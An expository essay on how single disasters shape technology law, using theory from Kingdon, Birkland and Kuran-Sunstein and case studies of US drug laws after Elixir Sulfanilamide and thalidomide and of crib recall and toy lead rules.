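# Incident-Driven Legislation: How Single Disasters Have Shaped Technology Law and What That Predicts for AI

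## What incident-driven laws are and how scholars explain them

Legislatures often pass a technology law soon after one widely reported disaster. An incident-driven law is one whose passage or content can be traced to a particular event, called the triggering incident, such as a poisoning, a plane crash or a theft of personal records. Some of these laws are named laws, which carry the name of a person harmed in the incident. A familiar example is Megan's Law, which lets American communities know when a convicted sex offender moves in. Scholars also call named laws "apostrophe laws" or "eponymous legislation."

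Governments have long passed laws in response to disasters. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists railroad accidents that led nineteenth-century governments to require safety equipment, cholera epidemics that led them to set up public health authorities, and London's "killer fogs," which led to pollution controls. Lawmakers can now write rules for artificial intelligence before a serious accident or after one, and the older cases are some guide to how much the timing matters.

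The definition uses the phrase "passage or content" because the two can have different origins. A disaster may prompt legislators to pass a text that officials wrote years earlier, perhaps to address a different danger, or it may shape the text from the start.

Other laws follow evidence that builds up slowly rather than a single event. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) cite the Acid Rain Program, part of the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, as a regulatory change without a preceding crisis. Political scientists call this slowly accumulating evidence, such as accident counts, pollution readings and disease statistics, "indicators". In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) studied how Congress reacted to epidemics and concluded that indicators and sudden events lie on a continuum. COVID-19 cases mounted so fast that politicians and the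 public came to treat the whole pandemic as one event. A law that follows the tenth crash of the same kind also falls between the two.

### Kingdon's streams and the policy window

Most scholars who explain such laws start from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* dealt with the US federal government. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, Kingdon treated noticing problems, working out options, and choosing among them as separate "streams" that run all the time, at different speeds and largely independently. He rejected the textbook picture of lawmaking, in which a politician notices a problem, officials work out the options, and the politician then picks the best.

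The problem stream consists of the conditions people want government to fix. There are always far more of these than officials have time for, and attention jumps between them.

The proposal stream (Kingdon's term was "policy stream") moves slowly. Researchers, congressional staff, civil servants and interest groups draft ideas, circulate them, hold hearings and revise. An idea survives if it looks technically workable, fits specialists' values, has a tolerable cost, and might be acceptable to the public and elected officials. Many ideas were first developed to address some other problem or to justify an agency's existence.

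The politics stream contains elections, the balance of parties, the pressure of organised groups, and what officials believe the national mood to be.

A law becomes possible when the three coincide, a short period that Kingdon called a policy window. For a disaster, the sequence is roughly as follows. A proposal already exists but has no powerful supporter. The disaster draws attention to a problem that the proposal could plausibly address. A "policy entrepreneur", someone who has worked on the proposal for years, presents it as the remedy. Legislators now have a motive to act, and they vote before attention moves elsewhere. If any of these elements is missing, the window closes, and Cairney and Zahariadis stress that most windows close unused.

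Drafting a law takes longer than attention to a disaster lasts, so the text usually has to be written before the disaster happens. Kingdon wrote of advocates who "lie in wait" with their solutions. Officials may also keep their attention on a problem only when they know a solution is available, so an existing draft can be part of the reason a disaster becomes a political issue.

An issue that reaches the agenda may still be far from becoming law. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later work that splits Kingdon's window in two. In the "agenda window", a problem and a proposal come together. In the "decision window", different people have to get the proposal past vetoes, party vote counts and bargaining.

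The streams framework is too easy to fit to a law after it has passed. Almost any such law had a problem, a text and willing legislators, so finding all three explains little. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether scholars can turn the streams from a flexible metaphor into something they can measure. For incident-driven laws, the framework's useful, checkable questions are whether a draft existed before the incident and who brought it forward.

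### Focusing events, and why many of them lead to nothing

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for disasters that draw attention to a problem but also for crises, powerful symbols, and even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined a "potential focusing event" more narrowly. Such an event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or shows that worse harm is possible, and affects a definable area or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same time, so officials cannot describe it first. Birkland called these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

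Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they produce different politics. The 1989 oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* did visible damage and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had effects that people could not see, happened when opinion on nuclear power was already polarised, and led to less concrete results.

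Several things can stop an event from leading to a law. Signé reports Birkland's finding that much depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the causes are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. When groups on both sides are ready, more attention may only bring more conflict. School shootings in the United States take up a great deal of agenda space but seldom change policy, which DeLeo and colleagues attribute to rival campaigners who flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. They also cite research in which windows for policy change tended to open as experience of the same failure accumulated, rather than after single events.

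Passing a law is also weak evidence that lawmakers learned from a disaster. Congress enacted eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020. DeLeo and colleagues judge that these laws paid for relief, testing and care or loosened existing programmes, and that none tried to prevent the next pandemic.

### Two readings of lawmaking after a crisis

If the policy window does open and a law passes, whether that is a good outcome depends on how the disaster affected people's beliefs. Scholars disagree about that effect.

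Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, give the gloomier account. They start from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and add two social mechanisms. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt the belief that others seem to hold, which makes the belief more convincing to the next person. In a reputational cascade, people who privately doubt the danger keep quiet or play along because doubt looks callous. Each statement about the danger makes it easier to call to mind, so it seems likelier and people make more such statements. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade, and the activists, journalists or officials who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

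Their main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that the local government built around a dump holding more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The canal overflowed in 1976. From 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised her neighbours and kept the story in the national news, and people who questioned the health scare came under fierce attack. The authorities relocated 239 families in 1978, and President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more in 1980. That year Congress passed the Superfund statute on abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the programme. Yet a 1982 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study of 6,000 soil, air and groundwater samples found no evidence of contamination, and state follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among residents. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that the money could have saved many more lives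 elsewhere.

EPA staff were already drafting an ambitious law on waste sites before the publicity of 1978, which fits Kingdon's theory rather well. By Kuran and Sunstein's own account, then, the cascade explains why Superfund passed much better than it explains where the idea came from.

In their third case, the government responded faster. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people aboard, a new White House commission proposed extra safeguards against terrorism in 45 days. Most of them took effect soon after and directly cost taxpayers about $400 million a year. None of the recovered wreckage pointed to a bomb or missile. Kuran and Sunstein add that costlier and slower air travel pushes some people into cars, which are much more dangerous, so the measures may have caused deaths.

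They do not condemn every strong reaction. If millions of people see the same crash and each independently recognises a serious risk, there is no cascade. Cascades can also do good by ending public indifference to a problem that officials have long neglected.

The more hopeful reading is that disasters provide new information. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, in *Policy Shock* (2017), a volume on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, acknowledge that crises often bring new evidence to light and that reforms can build on it. The editors write in the introduction that agencies, legislative committees and official commissions usually investigate the causes and consider whether better policy might have prevented the event. Permanent investigative bodies, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, exist to make this learning routine.

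A single disaster should change a risk estimate a lot when little is known about a technology, but hardly at all when there are decades of records and the accident is of a familiar kind. Suppose a regulator thinks a new kind of machine is equally likely to fail catastrophically once in ten years or once in a thousand. If a catastrophe happens in the first year, the odds become a hundred to one in favour of the higher rate, because the accident was a hundred times more probable under it. An accident may also reveal a mechanism that no engineer had thought of, which can matter more than any change in the estimated frequency.

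So the two camps can agree on every fact about an event and still disagree on whether public belief moved toward the truth or away from it. Both can happen in the same crisis. In *Recalibrating Risk*, Wiener (2014) writes that a crisis with an identifiable victim and a villain stirs outcry, while experts may learn from it or simply seize the opportunity. How fast a law passes is a rough clue to whether it reflects lessons from the event. Balleisen notes that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because causes are hard to establish and remedies hard to design. A law that passes within weeks can hardly rest on a finished investigation, so most of the knowledge in it predates the crisis.

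### Three questions to put to any case

Comparing a law's text with the incident that triggered it is much easier than reconstructing what legislators believed, which is rarely possible. Three questions cover most of the comparison. The first, called the counterfactual test, is whether the law would have prevented the incident had it been in force. The second is about coverage, meaning how the products, people and conduct that the law reaches compare with those that produce the harm. The third is whether the text was a pending bill, meaning a proposal already drafted or introduced when the incident happened.

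In an invented example, a motorised wall bed folds up on a hotel guest, Ada, and kills her. Investigators find the failure mode, the specific way the product went wrong. After a power cut, the bed's control software ignored the sensor that detects a person's weight. Five months later the state legislature passes Ada's Law, which requires hotels to have wall-bed hinges inspected every year.

The law fails the counterfactual test because the hinges were sound and Ada's bed would have passed the inspection. Coverage is also poor if the state has 2,000 such beds in hotels and 18,000 in private homes with the same software. The text of the inspection clause came from a hotel licensing bill that had sat in committee for three years, and the bill's sponsor had been thinking of lifts.

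These questions can have different answers. A ban on the exact model of bed that killed Ada would pass the counterfactual test but protect almost nobody else. A rule that every powered bed must stop when its sensor signal is missing would pass the test and also cover the homes. A law on worn hinges would fail the test, but it could still save lives if worn hinges injure more people than faulty software does. It would then be a decent law, though the accident would be a misleading argument for it. A bill that was already pending isn't better or worse for that reason alone, because critics have had years to find mistakes in the draft, but its drafters could not have known about this accident.

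The counterfactual test needs some care because having a rule in force does not guarantee that it would have prevented the accident. The rule may have no inspectors to enforce it, and a manufacturer who ignored the old rules might have ignored the new one.

### Why famous cases mislead

People remember incidents that led to laws, but hardly anyone remembers those after which legislators did nothing, and nobody lists them the way a statute book lists laws. If a hundred comparable accidents produce five laws, a book about those five will make it look as if accidents reliably change the law.

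Scholars acknowledge that they chose their cases selectively. Balleisen and colleagues chose crises that typically did lead to regulatory change because they wanted to study how that change happens. They point to mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that perhaps produced no significant regulatory change. They also quote an earlier complaint by Carpenter and Sin that the link between crisis and regulation is a "commonplace assertion" that almost nobody had examined. Kuran and Sunstein chose their examples to illustrate regulation without sound evidence behind it, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they are exploiting the reader's own availability heuristic.

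The second kind of selection, in which writers choose cases that suit their argument, matters as much as the first. Critics of crisis laws will collect scares, and defenders will collect disasters that never recurred. Both may miss a law that succeeded, because the harm it prevents no longer makes news.

Testing whether incidents cause laws requires knowing how often a law follows an incident and how often a similar law passes without one. Even a long list of famous laws cannot provide either rate, so the statistical studies start from a list of incidents and then check which were followed by laws.

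## Drug laws after Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

A well-documented case can show which parts of a law came from the incident and which had already been drafted, though one case cannot supply those rates. The American drug laws that people most often cite as responses to disaster are the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 and its Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. David Cavers, who had helped draft the 1938 act, gave an unusually good account of its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a few months after Congress passed it.

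### The elixir

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that worked against streptococcal infections, and doctors had given it safely for some time as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The product was 72 percent diethylene glycol, with raspberry extract, saccharin and caramel for flavour (Akst, 2013, *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*). Massengill's laboratory checked how it looked, tasted and smelled. Nobody tested it on animals or looked up the solvent, although medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could destroy the kidneys.

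The company began shipping 240 gallons of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, about a cluster of deaths. Its laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the association issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of the deaths three days later, from a physician in New York. The victims, many of them children with sore throats, suffered kidney failure and severe pain for one to three weeks, and doctors had no antidote. Akst gives the toll as 71 adults and 34 children, though other counts differ slightly.

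The FDA sent nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. They read through shipping records and sales slips, 20,000 of them in one establishment, and tried to trace patients whom the druggist had recorded only as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". In South Carolina an inspector found a bottle on a dead man's grave, where his family had placed his medicines by custom. The search recovered all but about six gallons, which caused all the deaths. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018), an address on the 1938 Act, cites an estimate that the full 240 gallons could have killed more than 4,000 people.

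The government's legal ground for seizing the bottles was misbranding. Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a lethal drug was legal if it met its own stated strength and its label was accurate. But an "elixir" was by definition a solution in alcohol, and this one contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no authority to recover it. The company paid a fine of $26,000, the largest in the history of the 1906 Act. Its owner, Samuel Massengill, said that there had been "no error in the manufacture of the product". The factory had indeed followed the recipe exactly, and the failure was that a company could sell a new formula without testing it.

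### What the pending bill lacked

When the deaths began, Congress had been considering a replacement for the 1906 Act for more than four years. FDA officials, lawyers from the Department of Agriculture and three outside advisers, including Cavers, had written the first version in the spring of 1933. Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, sponsored it within the administration. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced it that June and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

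The drafters had familiar abuses in mind. The FDA put together an exhibit to show Congress and the public what the 1906 Act allowed, and a reporter named it the "American Chamber of Horrors". According to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, the exhibit included an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman, a radium tonic that killed people slowly, and Banbar, a worthless "cure" for diabetes.

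Many industries fought the bill. Makers of patent medicines wanted to limit how many shipments of one product the FDA could seize at once. Magazine and newspaper publishers worried about advertising revenue. Apple growers disliked the FDA's limits on lead and arsenic residues and wanted judges to be able to overrule them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed advertising, lobbied hard to keep the FDA out of that field, and in June 1936 the House killed the bill over that issue by 190 votes to 70. Even so, Cavers saw little reason at any point to doubt that some new law would pass, and the bill's supporters were fighting to keep it from being ineffective.

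None of these versions required a company to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The drafters had instructions to keep the FDA as an agency that detected violations after the event. Cavers thought that a licensing system would protect consumers much better, but that Congress would never have accepted one, and he doubted that the science of the day could support it. He wrote that the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if Congress had enacted any of the earlier versions. The FDA would have had a sounder reason to seize the bottles, because the pending bill covered drugs that were dangerous when taken as directed, but it would still have been seizing them after people had died.

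Before the end of 1937, Copeland introduced a new bill to fill the gap by barring from interstate commerce any drug "not generally recognized as safe" unless the Secretary of Agriculture had found that it was not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a more complete version, which a House committee then inserted into the main bill.

### How the 1938 Act worked

Under the new section, a company had to send the government an application before it could sell a new drug. The application had to include reports of the company's safety investigations, the drug's ingredients and composition, a description of how the company made it, the proposed labelling, and samples on request. The Secretary could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate, showed the drug to be unsafe, or failed to show that it was safe, if the manufacturing controls were poor, or if there was too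 little information to judge. A company could appeal to a federal court. The Secretary could also suspend the drug if evidence of danger turned up later.

If the Secretary did nothing, the application took effect after 60 days, or after up to 180 if officials gave notice that they needed longer. This was closer to a veto with a deadline than to pre-market approval, the term used in the FDA's own history. An overworked or timid official could let a drug onto the market by not acting on its application.

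The Secretary could also exempt drugs supplied to qualified experts for experimental use. The law needed some such exemption because a company could not test a drug on patients if it had to prove the drug safe before supplying any.

The section easily passes the counterfactual test, because Massengill had no safety investigations to report and a few animal tests would have revealed the poison. The company might have avoided review by treating the elixir as another form of an accepted medicine and never applying, but that would itself have been a violation.

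The section also had good coverage, because it applied to new drugs in general, not just solvents or liquid medicines. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, had argued at the time that the elixir was one of a series of such cases. Dinitrophenol, another new drug that its makers had marketed recklessly, had already killed and blinded people. The section did much less about contamination. *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines* recounts how cough syrups containing the same poison killed more than 300 children in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia in 2022. Those were familiar medicines with a toxic contaminant, which a review of the recipe before sale does not catch.

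Most of the 1938 Act came from a pending bill, but the section that would have saved Massengill's customers was new.

### How much the deaths explain

In the usual account, which the FDA gives, public outcry reshaped the bill's drug provisions and pushed it through Congress. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) use the 1938 Act to examine this kind of account, which they call the "tragedy narrative" of regulation. In that narrative, a dramatic event rouses the public, and elected officials respond with a law. Scholars contrast this narrative with capture theory, the theory that regulation tends to serve the industries it governs.

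Political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues this more fully in his 2010 book *Reputation and Power*, which a former FDA employee reviewed in Asterisk. He holds that the FDA and its allies in Congress, more than the catastrophe itself, were the main cause of the change, because they shaped how others understood the deaths. Newspapers had given the elixir limited coverage. By Carpenter's account, most of the victims were African-American men, and the press took little notice of them. Public sympathy grew only after a report by the Secretary of Agriculture described the death of a young white girl. The report printed her mother's letter and a photograph, according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*. It presented the deaths as avoidable and the law as in need of change.

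Much in Cavers suggests that public pressure did not force the 1938 Act through. In five years, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the Act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill.

Carpenter also says that the FDA had been pressing for authority to approve drugs before 1937. If so, its officials left that authority out of the bills they helped write, and Cavers, who was there, says that the tragedy was "directly responsible" for the new-drug section. It seems that the deaths made premarket review possible and that officials made sure Congress drew that lesson from them.

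The deaths helped the rest of the bill much less. The Senate passed Copeland's new-drug measure without debate in May 1938. But in January, three months after the poisonings, the House had voted to leave drug advertising with the FTC, and the FDA's supporters never reversed that decision. On 1 June the House passed the main bill with a court-review clause that favored apple growers. The clause was so damaging that the Secretary of Agriculture had said he would rather keep the 1906 Act. Negotiators from the two chambers softened the clause, and President Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June.

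It is unclear whether the bill would have passed that year without the elixir deaths. Junod, an FDA historian, is unsure that it would have passed at all without public support, whereas Cavers always expected some law. Junod also repeats, without vouching for it, a story from the papers of Ruth Lamb, the FDA's education officer. While the bill was stalled in the Senate, a rumour spread that Shirley Temple might play a child victim in a film about the elixir, which infuriated one of the last holdouts. Lamb hinted that the rumour was a ruse. If so, someone was still trying to keep the deaths in legislators' minds eight months later.

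### Thalidomide and the 1938 safety power

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies eventually sold it in 46 countries. According to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, the drug blocked the growth of the baby's arms and legs if a woman took it between about the 35th and 49th day of pregnancy. In November 1961 the German geneticist Widukind Lenz linked the drug to the birth defects, and it came off the market that month. *Thalidomide-Revisited* puts the number of affected children at more than 10,000.

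In the United States, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer. Unless she objected, the drug would reach pharmacies within 60 days. Kelsey told the company more than once that its application was incomplete, which kept the deadline from running out. The FDA was worried about nerve damage in adults. Nobody yet knew about the birth defects, and the drug was still not on sale in America when Lenz reported them. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts 17 American cases, against more than 2,500 in Germany.

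Congress wrote the section because of a poisonous solvent, but it also kept out thalidomide, whose danger was entirely different, because it required evidence of safety in general and did not list the dangers to look for. None of the bills before October 1937 would have given Kelsey the power to keep the drug out. She also had some luck, since her doubts concerned a different side effect, nerve damage, and a company with better data on it might have won approval before Lenz published.

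Thalidomide still reached some Americans, mainly through the exemption for experimental drugs. Before 1962, as *Orphans in the Market* describes, companies could send experimental drugs to qualified investigators as long as the label identified them as experimental. Richardson-Merrell supplied thalidomide to American doctors this way while its application was pending. The company did not have to tell the FDA which doctors had it, and the doctors did not have to tell their patients that the pills were experimental.

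### Kefauver's bill and the timed leak

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who led the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, had been holding hearings on the drug industry because he thought medicines cost too much. His bill would have made patent holders license their drugs to competitors after a few years, among other measures to lower prices. It also required companies to prove that a drug worked, partly because Kefauver objected to high prices for new products that were no better than old ones. The FDA helped draft the legislation, but by the summer of 1962 the bill was failing in Congress.

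European doctors had known about thalidomide's dangers for more than half a year by then. Helen Taussig, an American physician, had heard of them in January and crossed the Atlantic to investigate. None of this helped Kefauver's bill. In July Morton Mintz of the *Washington Post* published an article about Kelsey, the FDA "heroine" who had kept the drug off the American market. In August President Kennedy gave her a medal at a widely publicised ceremony, and in October Congress passed the amendments.

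Kefauver's subcommittee had given Mintz the story. Carpenter, quoted in Asterisk, calls it "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation". This fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, because Senate staff knew the story before the public did and chose both when to release it and whom to present as its heroine. Most of the harm had also happened abroad, so for American legislators the event was a near miss, and the public hears about a near miss only if someone publicizes it.

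The resulting law left out most of Kefauver's price provisions. It required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. It also ended the automatic 60-day rule, so a drug could go on sale only after the FDA approved it. Companies had to give the FDA information before testing a drug on people and keep records of the trials, and the FDA could stop a trial. Doctors had to get consent from the people they tested drugs on, except where they judged this impracticable or against the patient's interests.

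### Which clauses answered thalidomide

The effectiveness rule probably would not have prevented the thalidomide disaster, because the drug worked. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* describes it as very effective, both as a sedative and against nausea, and a company with years of European sales could presumably have proved this. Longer trials might have exposed the nerve damage sooner, but they would also have given the drug to more American women.

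The rules on experimental use dealt directly with how Americans had come to take thalidomide. With a record of which doctors held the tablets, the FDA could have recalled them soon after Lenz's report, and some women would have refused the pill if they had known it was experimental. But an official reading a trial plan in 1960 would have had little reason to ask about pregnancy, and the consent clause gave doctors a broad exception. These rules would probably have reduced the 17 cases without eliminating them. The effect of ending automatic approval is harder to judge, since Kelsey had kept the drug off the market without that change. It was a safeguard for later applications, which might go to a less stubborn reviewer.

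The trial rules applied to experimental drugs generally, and the effectiveness rule applied retroactively to drugs introduced since 1938. The FDA later removed many of those older drugs because they did not work.

The effectiveness requirement was in Kefauver's bill before most Americans had heard of thalidomide, but Congress added the consent clause after the *Post* story. The 1938 Act developed similarly. Its long pending text dealt with older complaints, and the clause that best fitted the incident was a late addition. When a sponsor presents a pending bill as the remedy for a new disaster, the provisions that address the disaster are therefore more likely to be in the late amendments than in the original text.

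### Was the mismatch a fault?

Critics tend to object to both laws. *Dying for Regulatory Reform*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that favours deregulation, cites them as evidence that Congress overreacts to health crises. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that legislators hurriedly committed the country to animal testing in 1938, although animals are poor guides to how humans react. Thalidomide gives that argument some support, because the early safety tests were on rodents and missed the danger. The elixir does not support it, because simple animal tests would have shown that it was deadly, and the Act's requirement for safety investigations was general.

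The more serious complaint about the 1962 amendments is that thalidomide gave Congress no way to judge how strict a rule on effectiveness should be. Thalidomide was a reason for caution about dangerous drugs, but an effectiveness rule delays good drugs as well as useless ones and makes all of them more expensive to develop. Both problems turned out to be real. Critics in the following decades complained of a "drug lag", in which new medicines reached Europeans first, and the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the amendments cost patients more than they saved. Drugs for rare diseases became known as "orphans" because no company would pay for the trials.

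The case for the effectiveness rule has to rest on other evidence, and there was plenty of it. Cavers pointed out that a diabetic who took Banbar instead of insulin would die as surely as if the harmless weed in it were a poison. Yet a jury had acquitted Banbar's maker under the old law, which covered false claims only if they were also fraudulent. The Milbank Memorial Fund describes an exhibit that set thank-you letters from Banbar's customers next to the same customers' death certificates. The 1938 Act let the FDA challenge claims in court if it could show they were false, but the agency still struggled because judges and juries heard from patients who were sure the product had helped them. Requiring controlled studies before sale removes that difficulty, since the company has to produce the proof and testimonials do not count.

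Kefauver's hearings had examined the rule before anyone leaked a story about Kelsey, so it had received more scrutiny than the consent clause, which matched the incident and contained a large loophole. The Asterisk reviewer, who worked in the FDA's drug centre, credits the agency's demand for rigorous evidence with making randomised trials standard in drug development, but concedes that its standards have sometimes made trials prohibitively expensive.

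The mismatch is therefore a fair criticism of the argument used to pass the 1962 law, but a weak criticism of the law itself. Congress could have justified requiring proof that drugs are effective by citing Banbar, whereas thalidomide was no reason to require it. If Congress had addressed only the problems that thalidomide exposed, it would have regulated experiments and left the next drug like Banbar on sale until the FDA could prove in court that its label was false.

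## Consumer product laws: cribs, toys, pool drains and cars

On 12 May 1998 a portable crib collapsed at nap time in a licensed day care home in Chicago. Its top rails folded into a V and strangled Danny Keysar, who was 16 months old. State inspectors had approved the home eight days earlier. His parents thought his death was a freak accident until the day before the funeral, when they learned that the manufacturer had recalled the crib in 1993 after three other children had died the same way.

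In both 1938 and 1962, Congress took a drug bill that predated the disaster and added the clause that best fitted what had happened. The provision named after Danny, by contrast, was written in response to his death but became law ten years later, as part of a statute about a different danger.

### Why the recall failed

Zivan's engineering ethics case study *Playskool Travel-Lite Crib (Part B)* reconstructs the recall from court papers. Kolcraft Enterprises sold about 11,600 of the cribs under Hasbro's Playskool brand. It did not know who owned them because it had put no registration card in the box, and the crib had been off the shelves for almost a year. Kolcraft sent shops a thin, letter-size black-and-white poster with a drawing of the crib that left out the Playskool name. A lawyer at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that oversees such recalls, objected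 that shops had received the poster before his staff could suggest changes. The JC Penney chain could reach buyers more easily because it had its catalogue customers' addresses.

By June 1996 Kolcraft could account for 2,736 cribs, but nobody knew what had happened to the other 76 percent. The CPSC closed the case because returns had stopped and it had no recent reports of injuries, although a fourth child had died the previous July.

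A month before Danny's death, the CPSC tried again with a video about recalled products that were probably still in people's homes. Felcher, a journalist and family friend who investigated the recall for *Mother Jones* in 1998, found that 140 television stations used the video, none of them in Chicago. Three months after Danny died, a sixth child died in the same model in New Jersey.

The rails could fold with a child inside, and the warning did not reach the people using the crib.

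### Registration cards and nursery standards

Danny's parents, Linda Ginzel and Boaz Keysar, founded the campaign group Kids In Danger, and Representative Jan Schakowsky of Illinois became their sponsor in Congress. When the family settled its lawsuit against the companies for $3 million, she already had a bill in Congress to require testing of durable children's products, according to a news report kept by her office.

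The bill the House passed in October 2007 dealt only with recall warnings. It applied to twelve kinds of nursery product, including cribs, high chairs and strollers. Manufacturers had to attach a postage-paid registration card to each product, keep a list of the people who registered, write to them if there was a recall, and mark the product permanently with its maker, model and date. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Danny Keysar Child Product Safety Notification Act* (2007) cites as the model a card scheme for children's car seats that had run since 1993. Owners obtained repairs for 14 percent of recalled seats before the scheme began and 22 percent after it began.

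Ginzel told Congress in 2004 that her son would be alive if the crib had come with a registration card, in testimony that the Consumer Federation of America (2018) quotes. Later evidence makes that look optimistic. CPSC's *Staff Report to Congress Pursuant to Section 104(d)* (2016) draws on replies from 16 of 37 firms that had recalled nursery products, covering 21 recalls. Where the products had come with cards, an average of 13 percent of buyers had registered, ranging from 1 to 45 percent. At the average rate, Kolcraft would have had about one chance in eight of knowing where Danny's crib was.

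Buyers returned or repaired 33 percent of the products in those 21 recalls. The rate for consumer products in general is about 6 percent, according to CPSC data cited by the Consumer Federation of America. The cards can explain only a little of that gap. In the recalls where every product had a card, 12 percent of buyers registered, but the firms tried to contact 34 percent directly because they also had sales and customer-service records. Firms with well-run recalls may also have been more likely to answer the survey. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) concludes that recalls with direct notice are the most effective kind, so the drafters were right that writing to owners works, but postcards were a poor way to collect the addresses.

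Registration also misses anyone who gets a crib from a cousin or a yard sale. Representative Cliff Stearns, who supported the bill, admitted in the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Danny Keysar Child Product Safety Notification Act* (2007) that no registration programme would reach them. The permanent label was meant for these owners, but it helps only those who think to look up the model.

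The Keysar bill first addressed the other failure mode, the folding rails, in December 2007, when a House committee made it part of a much larger bill. The new version required the CPSC to turn the industry's voluntary standards for nursery products into binding rules, or to write stricter ones, for at least two product types every six months. Congress enacted this requirement in August 2008 as section 104 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act.

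A binding standard might have saved Danny, depending on the test. Kolcraft claimed, without records to prove it, that the rails withstood about four times the twisting force used in a federal toy test before they folded. The crib would have passed a weak standard. But by the time the CPSC wrote its rules, at least 19 children had died in portable cribs of similar design, so the standard-writers knew what to test for. The crib rules also apply to child care facilities and hotels, for which the 1993 recall had made no one responsible.

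Standards also give the CPSC a reason to act that does not depend on the number of deaths. On 3 December 2026 it announced the recall of about 14,000 high chairs because they lacked the attached restraint that the high-chair standard requires (CPSC, 2026). In 1993, by contrast, the agency had acted in response to the deaths of three infants.

*What's in a Name?* (Fanarraga, 2020) finds that most named federal laws serve agendas their sponsors already had. Danny's cards are an exception, since nobody was campaigning for them before his case.

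### The lead rules that came with them

The larger bill was a response to the many toy recalls of 2007, which some people called "the summer of recalls". Many of the toys were made in China, and some were coated with lead paint. Consumer groups had complained for decades that the CPSC was too weak, with little success. The agency's staff had shrunk from 978 in 1980 to 393 in 2007 (Mulock, 2009, *Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Congressional Research Service). The recalls led to a 28 percent budget increase for the agency within months and a new statute within about a year.

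Federal rules already limited lead in paint to 0.06 percent before 2008, so toys with more than that were illegal, but the law did not require independent testing. The 2008 Act made manufacturers send children's products to approved laboratories for testing before sale. For a factory making a million painted toy trains, this requirement passes the counterfactual test about as well as any rule could.

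The Act went further, though. It limited the lead in every accessible part of every product meant for children of 12 or under, painted or not, starting at 600 parts per million and falling in steps to 100. The limit took effect on 10 February 2009, and it applied to goods already on the shelves. Trouble followed at once:

- The CPSC's lawyers advised publishers that they had to test all books for children under 12.
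- Motorcycle dealers withdrew about $100 million worth of child-sized bikes because the battery terminals and tyre stems contained too much lead.
- Charity shops did not have to test second-hand clothes and toys, but faced penalties if they sold anything over the limit.

Testing was especially hard on small makers because laboratories charge much the same to test a design whether a firm makes fifty of it or fifty thousand. A craftsman selling a few dozen wooden toys could owe more for tests than he earned from the toys.

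The CPSC said the Act let it exempt a product only if using it would put no lead at all into a child's body, and did not let it postpone the deadline. Some members of Congress thought the agency was being needlessly rigid. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's version of the bill, the *Consumer Product Safety Modernization Act* (2007), would have let the agency exempt materials that did no harm to health and postpone the deadlines by up to 180 days if the cost to smaller firms was excessive.

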